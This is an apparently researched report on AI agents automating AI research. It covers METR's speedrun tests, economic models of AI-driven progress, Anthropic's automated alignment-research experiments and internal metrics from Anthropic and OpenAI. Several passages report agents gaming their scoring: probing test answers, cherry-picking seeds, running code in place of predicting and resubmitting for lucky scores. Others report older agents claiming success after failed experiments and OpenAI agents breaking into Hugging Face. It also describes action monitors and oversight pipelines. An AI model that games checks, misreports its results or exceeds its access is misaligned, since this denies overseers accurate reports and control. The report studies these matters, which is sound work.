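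Each agent started from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. It could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of running the model, and use 32 H100 chips for experiments. METR then re-ran the agents' best versions many times to separate real gains from lucky timings. The apparent progress of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be noise, but the two newest models did better.

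| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain that held up in repeat runs | about 1.5% | about 1% |
| Share of that gain the contest's maintainer would accept | roughly 60% | roughly 50% |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| Expenditure horizon if 1% costs people $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would make equal progress. METR's main estimate for Opus 4.8 is $3,300, and below that budget the agent would make more progress than a person. With $10,000, people would gain about 4 per cent, while the agent gained 1.5 per cent. The horizon varies greatly with the estimate of human cost, which is very uncertain, so the gains are more reliable than the horizon.

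The agents also spent money inefficiently. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of the cost in most runs. METR expects that a better scaffold would achieve the same gains for much less money, but doubts that it would raise the best speed the agents reached, since they mostly tried variations on the same few settings. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs", useful for this program but less so for other models. He rejected some as too brittle, including one that stopped training at the first check where the model reached the target.

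METR discarded an earlier set of runs because the agents had memorized some of the answers. Those runs started from a record set in 2024, and at least one model wrote that it would apply improvements it remembered from later in the contest. A company that tests its models on well-known training code could easily mistake this kind of recall for discovery.

The newest models might do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5. According to Anthropic, Opus 5 wastes less effort on dead ends and checks its own work more reliably, which would help with the faults METR saw. METR also tested agents working alone, so its results don't show how much faster a contributor would progress with an agent's help.

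### The apple-picking model

Mythos Preview made one piece of training code 52 times faster, and Opus 4.8, from about the same period, made another 1.5 per cent faster. Cunningham and Shetty's model explains how both can be true. In their model, a person can find every possible improvement to a program, while an agent can find only some of them but finds those faster and more cheaply. The agent's improvements may include ones that are hard for a person to find.

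Let *λ* be the share of apples within the agent's reach, *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ the money spent on people and on agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ the rates at which each finds apples. The share still on the tree is then

*λ* e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − *λ*) e^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ).

The first term counts the low apples, which both people and the agent can pick, and the second counts the high ones, which only people can pick. If *λ* is 0.4, an agent working alone leaves 60 per cent of the apples on the tree, however much it spends. Suppose instead that people have already picked half the apples at every height. Then 20 per cent of the original crop is left within the agent's reach and 30 per cent above it. The agent can pick that 20 per cent, which improves the program beyond the best that people had achieved, but a second identical agent would have nothing left to pick.

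This is why running an agent twice won't double the $3,300 worth of human work it does in one run. It also explains why the starting point matters so much. Untuned code has many easy improvements left to find, whereas by March 2026 dozens of people and a few agents had already found many of those in the NanoGPT code.

The model also implies that if agents find low apples ten times as fast per dollar as people do, and *λ* is still 0.4, a company should spend its budget on agents until a sixth of the low apples are left, and then on people. The agents improve the program in one jump, after which human work brings the same percentage gains per dollar as before. A better AI model can then reach higher apples, which produces another jump.

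Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that real progress would be smoother than this, because companies release models often and each human discovery gives agents new possibilities to explore. Their account also leaves out people who use agents as assistants. And it assumes that the model agents run on determines how far they can get. METR's agents roughly fit that assumption, since their progress flattened out, though a better scaffold might take agents further.

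In a second version of the model, the tree is AI research, and the apples make the robot taller. Better training methods produce a more capable AI, which can find improvements that the last one couldn't. Whether this continues depends on how many apples hang just above the robot's reach and how much taller each one makes it. If growing one centimetre lets the robot reach apples that add another 0.8 centimetres, the next gain is 0.64, and its growth levels off at a total of 5 centimetres. If the figure is 1.2, each gain is larger than the one before. Cunningham and Shetty present this version as a proof of concept, since nobody has measured how closely spaced the improvements are.

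### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the different parts of a training system. They suppose that it consists of two parts, with efficiencies *A*₁ and *A*₂, and that AI can improve only the second. If the costs of the two parts add up, the efficiency *A* of the whole is given by

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

*A* can't exceed *A*₁, however large *A*₂ becomes. This is Amdahl's law with a feedback loop added. While the second part accounts for most of the cost, each improvement to it makes training noticeably cheaper, so the company can train a better model, which may find the next improvement sooner. Progress can accelerate during this period. But each improvement also shrinks the second part's share of the cost, until improving it further makes hardly any difference and the acceleration ends. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, and they think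 AI progress is likely to have growth spurts because AI will be better at improving some parts of training than others.

A spurt can also end because one part of the training code reaches its limit. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity can become at most twice as fast. Training as a whole seems to have much more room to speed up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2 fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

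Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where changes are easy to check, as in making finished models run faster or finding better prompts, and smaller gains in the design of the model itself. Cunningham and Shetty likewise suspect that most improvements to the main stage of training large models are hard to find, because it takes so long to learn whether a change works.

### Can agents move on to the next bottleneck?

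Once an agent has sped up one step of training, it can turn to whichever step now takes the most time. Suppose training has three steps that take 30, 40 and 30 per cent of the time. Making the first step 52 times faster makes the whole run 1.42 times faster, and further work on that step would add almost nothing. If the agent then makes the second step 4 times faster, the whole run becomes about 2.5 times faster than it was originally. Doing the same for the third step makes it about 5.5 times faster.

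People have sped up the NanoGPT training code by moving from one bottleneck to another. The early records mostly changed the model's design, later ones changed how the work was spread across the chips, and recent ones increasingly concern kernels and the rule for adjusting weights. METR estimated in a July study that each 1 per cent gain took about the same human effort as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, although it doubts that this would hold over a wider range. Moving between bottlenecks therefore kept progress steady in a mature contest but did not accelerate it.

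Agents have begun to find bottlenecks too. GPT-5.5 examined how long each training step took, saw that loading the data was slow, and rebuilt that part of the program. The change gained only about 0.4 per cent, but the maintainer liked it best of all the agents' ideas. Anthropic adds that AI advances mostly by scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and seldom through flashes of genius. The speedrun gives this some support, since METR credits ideas it rates as shallow or moderate with a factor of about 21 out of the total 31. An agent that could make only ordinary improvements might therefore achieve a great deal if it could make them everywhere.

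The reply works less well where the next bottleneck isn't code that can be scored. Anthropic found that human review became the bottleneck once its engineers were producing much more code with AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments used the rest. Faster training code also speeds up many of those experiments, but somebody still has to decide which are worth running. Karpathy's agent could test an idea in five minutes, but METR notes that a company may have to spend millions of dollars on training before it knows whether a new method works in a large model.

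## AI agents given a research team's project

AI researchers decide which experiments are worth running. If an AI system replaces a team of them, the objection from the claims office no longer applies, because the team's job is to make better AI and its employer has the means to do it. A few experiments have given agents whole research projects. The agents did very well where a program could score their results and much worse where none could.

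### Can a weak model supervise a stronger one?

In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. People may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves, and researchers study a small version of this problem by having a weak model teach a stronger one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with half a billion weights and a student with 4 billion.

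In the main task, the models had to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The teacher labels the training examples and gets many of them wrong. A student that learns to copy those labels copies the mistakes too, and ends up no better than its teacher. But the larger model may already have a fair idea of what a good reply looks like, and the right training method might get it to follow the good labels and ignore the bad ones. The score for a method is

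performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score),

where the ceiling is what the same student scores after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent. A student that reaches 64.6 per cent has recovered 23 per cent of the gap, and one that reaches 79.4 per cent has recovered 97 per cent.

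Two researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best result was 23 per cent. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, a combined 800 hours, and reached 97 per cent. The agents' work cost about $18,000, including compute.

Each agent had its own isolated computer, the code for the researchers' methods, and tools for training models. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded their code so others could build on it. They worked best when the whole forum was copied to their own machines, where they could browse it and find results they would not have known to search for. A separate server held the correct answers and returned a score whenever an agent submitted predictions.

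People gave each agent a vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each training example gets. Without these hints, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and recovered much less of the gap, though still almost three times as much as the researchers had. More detailed guidance did harm, because agents that Wen and colleagues gave a fixed sequence of steps went straight to full training runs. Agents that chose their own steps first ran a small experiment to test an idea's main assumption.

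One of the simpler successful methods recovered 68 per cent of the gap. It trains the student first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, and then on all of them in smaller steps. Several other successful methods used approaches that the researchers had expected to fail.

### How far the 97 per cent holds up

The comparison favours the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in about 112 hours, while the agents put in 800. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, so they could practise on the test.

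Some agents exploited the scoring. An agent could change its answer to a single test question and see whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer. Others trained the same model with many random seeds and kept the version that happened to score best. On a side task, where the student model had to predict whether a piece of code was correct, agents ran the code instead. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that people detected and disqualified such entries.

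A better test is whether the methods work on tasks the agents had not practised on. The best method recovered 94 per cent of the gap in maths and 47 per cent in coding, which was still double what the researchers' methods recovered there. The second-best recovered 75 per cent in maths but made the student worse at coding. So at least one of the agents' methods works beyond the data they developed it on.

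It is less clear that the agents found anything Anthropic can use. The company tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, and the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect that they applied the method too crudely. The summary lists it as the agents' most effective, but the technical report describes the one tested as having recovered 78 per cent of the gap, so the best method may not have been tested at that scale. This trial matters most for recursive self-improvement, because a method can improve the next Claude only if it works on models of that size.

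### Ten alignment failures and 28 researchers

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tried the approach on a wider range of problems. Agents had to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small open models. These included agreeing with a user's false beliefs, lying under pressure and obeying instructions hidden in a document. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, and each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one chip.

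Each failure had three to five tests. The evaluator measured how much of the gap to a perfect score the training had closed on each test, then combined these shares with a geometric mean. The agents therefore had to improve on every test, because a method that closed 80 per cent of the gap on two tests and none on a third would score 0, whereas an ordinary average would give 53 per cent. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions. Before each training run, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper, which it could not revise after seeing the result.

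For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging after the trouble in April, but even those models were small by the standards of a leading AI company.

For a human comparison, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had worked in AI safety for at least a year, had written a paper on one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after an average of 6.4 hours.

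Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, mainly because the researchers could not iterate. Each researcher submitted one idea, which the study's team implemented, and had no chance to revise it. The agents saw a score after every attempt and could try again. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's other abilities intact. A researcher who had seen that result might well have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

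The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so it includes some luck. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents can produce a far larger number of promising methods than people can, and that people can then refine them.

They also gave the agents a researcher's idea to start from in 30 new runs, and compared these with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well. Every run began with a survey of the published literature, so the result doesn't show that agents can do without human ideas. On sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users, 98 per cent of the agents' methods were variations on one approach that built on a 2023 paper.

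Cheating was rarer than in April, or at least less successful. The monitors confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in two thirds of those the agent had only resubmitted the same method to try to get a better score by chance.

The study's closest experiment to self-improvement was a smaller one in which Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. That version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally adds. Sonnet 5 could only write training examples, not change the training method. It tried more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the model to 65 per cent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8.

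A model can thus help finish a stronger one. But the audit covers only those ten behaviours, and the training aimed to improve Opus 4.8's behaviour rather than its research ability, so a gain of this kind would not by itself speed up the next round.

### Two questions without a score

Anthropic describes the April experiment as an open-ended research project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead list it among tasks that a program can verify. They designed a test that doesn't rely on such a program, using the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was how to describe and control the personas that a language model can adopt. The other was how a model that works with tables of data could detect that the data had changed in character. An agent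 couldn't look up the findings, and its paper was graded by the researchers who wrote the two papers and had spent months on the same questions.

The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for the model's own use, and a separate budget for chips. One paper received a 2 ("reject") and the other a 1 ("strong reject") on the conference's 1-to-6 scale.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The only technical fault they needed human help with was a bug in the scaffold. Nine of the eleven colleagues who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not resolve.

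Both agents' research went wrong early. They began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the original authors', but dropped them after tests too small to settle anything. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but committed to an approach after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this "a huge leap".

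Criticism did not lead the agents to correct their approach. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. After some pilot runs, Kirgis and colleagues had also asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the agents' scaffold. It made sweeping changes based on single examples, and these did not seem to address the main problems.

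Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. But they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold and got similar results, except that this agent spent too fast and ran out of money after two days. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) supports their findings with a much larger sample. It sorts the failures in 800 runs on 100 research tasks into 45 patterns, and the main ones recur in all eight combinations of model and scaffold.

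These results may already be out of date, since companies have released stronger models, some of which Kirgis and colleagues plan to test. Some of the engineering may also remain unsolved. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

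### Papers that passed review

In 2025 the AI Scientist, a system built by the company Sakana, wrote three papers for a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. The reviewers did not know who had written the papers. One paper passed peer review, scoring above the threshold for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it, as agreed in advance.

The episode showed that a system could take an idea through experiments to a paper that reviewers found acceptable. It didn't show that the system could judge its own ideas, because, as *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) points out, researchers had picked three promising ones from the forty it generated. It also didn't show how often such a system succeeds. If workshop reviewers accept a mediocre paper 30 per cent of the time, there is a 66 per cent chance that they will accept at least one of three.

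Peer review is also inconsistent for papers written by people. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A reviewer with a few hours may be unable to tell whether a finding is right, let alone whether it would help anyone build a better model.

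Trehan and Chopra made four attempts of their own, using AI models from 2025. Three failed. The fourth produced a paper for Agents4Science, a conference that required an AI as first author and accepted 48 of 254 submissions. The paper reported that a plausible way of detecting attempts to trick a chatbot does not work well. People helped choose the idea, stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down the paper's claims.

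The agents showed poor judgement in the failed attempts. In one, a long training run hit a time limit with 1 per cent of its steps complete. The agent treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the new method, which was the point of the project, with a simpler standard one. In another, the existing method that the agent meant to improve on was performing 95 per cent below its published level, but the agent went ahead with the comparison.

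These older models also announced success when their experiments had clearly failed. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested made the opposite mistake, reporting negative results so cautiously that the graders struggled to find the point. Such reports are more honest, and a company could build on them more safely, but neither group of agents worked out what to try instead.

### Is research judgement improving?

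Anthropic says people are still better than AI at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, a skill many researchers call taste. The company has tried to measure a small part of it using records of its own staff at work.

Anthropic searched sessions from early 2026 in which a researcher and Claude were investigating an open problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of them, it found a point where the researcher took a direction that led nowhere before the session got back on track. It gave various Claude models the record up to that point and asked each what it would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, 51 per cent of the time, and that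 of Mythos Preview, in April 2026, 64 per cent of the time.

These percentages overstate how well the models did, because Anthropic deliberately selected moments when the researcher had made a poor choice. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time.

Suppose a share *d* of a researcher's decisions are detours and the rest are strong moves. The model then wins

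0.64*d* + 0.20(1 − *d*)

of the time, which reaches one half only if *d* is about 68 per cent. Few researchers go wrong that often. The sum is rough, because many real decisions fall somewhere between the two kinds, and a strong move leaves little room for a better one. But it suggests that replacing the researcher's choices with the model's would have made the average session worse.

Using Claude as a judge raises further doubts. It might favour suggestions that resemble its own, although the 20 per cent figure shows that it doesn't always do so. Hindsight is the harder problem, because the judge knew that the researcher's step had led to a detour, but nobody carried out the model's step to see whether it would have led to one too.

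Every model was tested on the same 129 moments, so the rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone. The increase is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, and Anthropic reasonably treats it as an early signal.

This test is still far from running a project. Anthropic had already located the moment when a better choice was available, whereas an agent working alone has to notice when it has reached one. The agents in the NeurIPS test carried on despite repeated rejections, which were signs that they had reached such a moment.

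Anthropic suggests that agents might make up for a lack of taste by trying many ideas. If each experiment takes few resources, they can find by trial and error what a gifted researcher would have guessed. The April result supports this, since the agents succeeded in directions that the researchers would have passed over. But the approach works only if something can pick out the good attempts. The agents with the NeurIPS questions could have run ten times as many experiments without identifying which ones would make a worthwhile paper.

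### Which parts of the work the agents covered

A research team chooses a question, decides what would count as an answer, thinks of methods, runs experiments, gives up on bad ideas and judges the results. The three main experiments divided this work between people and agents as follows.

| Part of the work | Weak teacher, strong student | Ten alignment failures | Two NeurIPS questions |
|---|---|---|---|
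| Choosing the question | People | People | People |
| Deciding what counts as success | People, as a score | People, as a set of tests | People, as the standard of a top conference |
| Proposing methods | Agents, with a vague hint | Agents | Agents, well at first |
| Writing code and running experiments | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Dropping a bad approach | Agents, guided by the score | Agents, guided by the score | Agents, poorly |
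| Checking the result | A program, then people | Programs and AI monitors | The original authors |

The agents did all the coding and experiments and proposed most of the methods. People chose every question and set every standard of success. How much this reliance on people slows AI progress depends on how much of the work already has a clear measure of success. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of the work needs open-ended research, and that AI progress may not require agents to be good at such research. Cunningham and colleagues say human labour could become the bottleneck if agents can do only some parts of research, and they give a lack of taste as one way this could happen.

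### What checks a result when there is no score?

When research aims to make models more capable, the company eventually tests it by training a model with the new method and seeing whether it does better. This is slow and expensive, and if the company changed twenty things at once, it may not learn which of them helped. But a useless idea will not keep producing better models, even if the paper about it was convincing.

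It is often hard to tell whether alignment research has succeeded. A method may appear to make a model honest when it has only made the model's dishonesty harder to detect. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. The company would then be wrongly confident that its next model was safe. Chen and colleagues add that safety may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. Automation could therefore speed up capability research more than safety research.

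AI reviewers might eventually provide the missing check. In the NeurIPS test, they raised many of the same objections as the human graders. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reliable AI reviewer could be used to train better research agents, much as tests are used to train better coding agents. But both papers in the test were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have done just as well. Testing whether these reviewers can recognise good research would require giving them good papers too.

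Until then, checking the work takes an expert's time. An agent can write a paper in six days for a few thousand dollars, and a company could run a thousand of them at once. If an expert needs two days to judge each paper, judging a thousand papers a week would take 400 experts working full time.

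## AI companies whose models do much of the development work

Anthropic and OpenAI don't reserve their agents for selected research projects. Their staff give agents ordinary work all day, and much of that work goes into the next model. One round of the process runs roughly like this:

1. People decide what the next model should do better and how much compute each project gets.
2. Copies of the current model write code, prepare data, launch experiments and watch them run.
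3. People, with help from other copies, check the results and choose which changes to keep.
4. The company trains a successor with those changes and tests it.
5. If the company approves the successor, staff switch their agents to it, and it does the same work in the next round.

The copy in the claims office takes no part in this and changes only when the AI company replaces it.

Some of the gains help the loop directly. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol helped improve the software that runs finished models, cutting the cost of running them by 20 per cent. If the saving also applies to research agents, OpenAI can run 25 per cent more of them on the same budget. But like Google's better scheduling rule, this is a one-time gain.

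People direct the work but see very few of the steps. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*. An automatic monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records a week for other programs to examine more closely, and those programs pass about 50 of them to a person.

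People can also stop part of the loop. In July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August it restricted its Astra model further because of the model's possible hacking abilities. Over the next week, according to OpenAI's September report *Research acceleration* (2026), computing power for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers gave more to other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. It seems a company can hold back one successor without slowing its research as a whole very much.

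### What Anthropic measures

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts only lines that reach production, which leaves out scripts and experiments. The true share is probably higher, because the count misses some of Claude's lines and the lines not credited to Claude include code that ordinary programs generate. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also puts his company's figure at 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code*. But people can still decide what a program should do when a model writes nearly all of its lines.

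The typical Anthropic engineer also merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the figure had hardly changed. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. An insurer that counted the words in its claims reports would see a similar increase after introducing an agent, because an agent can easily produce long reports.

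Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The company had not been willing to spend that much of an engineer's time on those errors, so the fixes were presumably worth less to it than four years of an engineer's work.

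In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with working without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question.

An outside review by METR (2026) was more critical of this kind of evidence. It concluded that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk. Its objections included the small sample, the coarse questions, Anthropic's framing of them, and METR's own earlier finding that people answer such questions badly. The March poll was larger, but the last objection also applies to it.

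Anthropic's newest measure, the R&D Automation Index, rates how far Claude has automated each piece of AI research. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at AL4 rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. More than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

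Part of the jump from 1 to 26 per cent in six months may come from where the line between the levels falls. If most tasks were already just below AL4 in February, a modest improvement would have moved many of them into AL4. Anthropic compiles the index from Slack messages and other internal records, so the index may miss what people decide in conversation or alone. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports two other weaknesses that the company concedes: no standard method exists for such measurements, and AI systems helped to rate the work of AI systems. The work that Claude leads could also be the routine part, in which case Claude's share of the progress would be smaller than its share of the work.

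### What OpenAI measures

In September OpenAI claimed that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. By this it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The claim is based on OpenAI's own measurements. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

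The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' unaided success rate on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13 to 35 per cent.

These gains are large, but the intern still depends on its supervisor. If a three-day project consists of three such day-long tasks, and an agent completes each one unaided 35 per cent of the time, it would complete all three without help only about 4 per cent of the time (0.35³). The real figure could be higher, because a capable agent may notice on the second day what went wrong on the first, but a person who steps in once or twice still makes a great difference.

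Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may also have changed which tasks they delegate. As people learn what agents are good at, they hand over more of those tasks, so part of the rise in the success rate may not come from better models.

The figures vary widely by kind of work, which the averages don't show. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the update.

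| Task | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models | 25% |

Agents do best at watching and explaining, and worst at building. The fourth row matters most for the loop because a new model learns from the practice problems and checkers that these environments supply. A company that could automate this work reliably would have automated much of the preparation for reinforcement learning. The last row is consistent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 20 per cent saving on this kind of software, because the model only helped with that project, and a model can be very useful to an engineer on a job it would usually fail alone.

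OpenAI also asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind its recent models, which counts of code can't show. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers in charge of pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text) credited every important idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working ideas out in conversation with the coding agent Codex. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another said that the idea was his own, but that it began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections about models released only about two months apart, so they can't establish a trend, but they are the most direct public evidence of a model contributing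 ideas to its successor.

### Counting agent hours

Until June, agents in OpenAI's research organisation worked fewer hours than people did. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. By October, the organisation was running 5.7 agent-days per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the output the typical research employee gets from agents has risen 124-fold since December.

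Such multiples are large mainly because the typical researcher hardly used agents at the beginning of the year. Hours are also a poor measure, because an agent that takes twice as long over the same job counts double, and one that spends a night pursuing a bad idea counts as a full day's work or more. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* points out that increases in measurable research activity don't establish faster scientific progress.

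In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at customer prices, and a tenth of the researchers used about $23,000 or more. A company wouldn't spend that much on something useless, though OpenAI's own cost is lower than those prices, and the researchers don't pay for what they use.

Asking people what they would give up to keep agents is a better way to judge how useful agents are, because respondents have to weigh them against something else they value. OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median respondent would give up 40 per cent of the team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. Taken literally, the first answer means that 60 people with agents do about as much as 100 without, so agents make each person 1/0.6, or about 1.7, times as productive.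 That is a substantial gain but much smaller than the fourfold one that Anthropic's staff reported. The 1.7 figure is rough, because the question was hypothetical and researchers may be reluctant to give up colleagues for other reasons.

### Does more activity produce more results?

Programmers have misjudged AI's effect on their speed before. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, some with AI tools and some without. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI.

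The trial used models from early 2025, so the slowdown it found isn't a reliable description of today's agents. METR's follow-up with newer tools suggested a speed-up, but many developers held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI, so the follow-up probably missed the tasks on which AI helps most. The original trial's lasting finding is that developers overestimated AI's effect on their speed by nearly 40 percentage points.

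Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, with no matching rise in downloads. Releasing a product also requires deciding what to build, fitting the pieces together and testing the whole, and those stages evidently did not speed up as much. An AI company has even more such stages because its product is a trained model.

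Anthropic's study of its own workforce, published in October, found that agents spend about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person to answer, decide or approve, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs*. By August, the agents that employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) reports that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced in these sessions could have taken more than half the working week. Setting up and supervising AI systems rose from 10 per cent of interactive sessions in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent the following spring.

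If agents wait four fifths of the time, a session that takes ten hours now would still take about eight even if the agent worked instantly. Starting more sessions at once keeps more agents busy, but each one adds to the queue for the same person's attention. Anthropic could shorten the queue by letting agents go ahead without asking, and its automated code reviewer is a step toward that. The company estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of claude.ai, which is useful, but someone else would still have to find the rest.

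The same study shows that Anthropic's technical teams have kept growing so far, even though the company has every reason to try replacing them with AI. The share of beginners among new hires to those teams fell from 27 per cent to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. AI may not be the only reason, because the company was also growing fast and changing in other ways. But the drop fits the other figures, since agents can do much of a beginner's work and someone experienced has to check it.

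### Has AI progress sped up?

If the loop is working, models should be improving faster than before. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model, so it can track progress even after models max out any one test. According to Epoch AI, the best model scored 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra), a rise of about 16 points a year. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. So while agents took on most of the coding, progress on this measure was perhaps 17 per cent faster than the trend, a difference that one unusually good release could produce.

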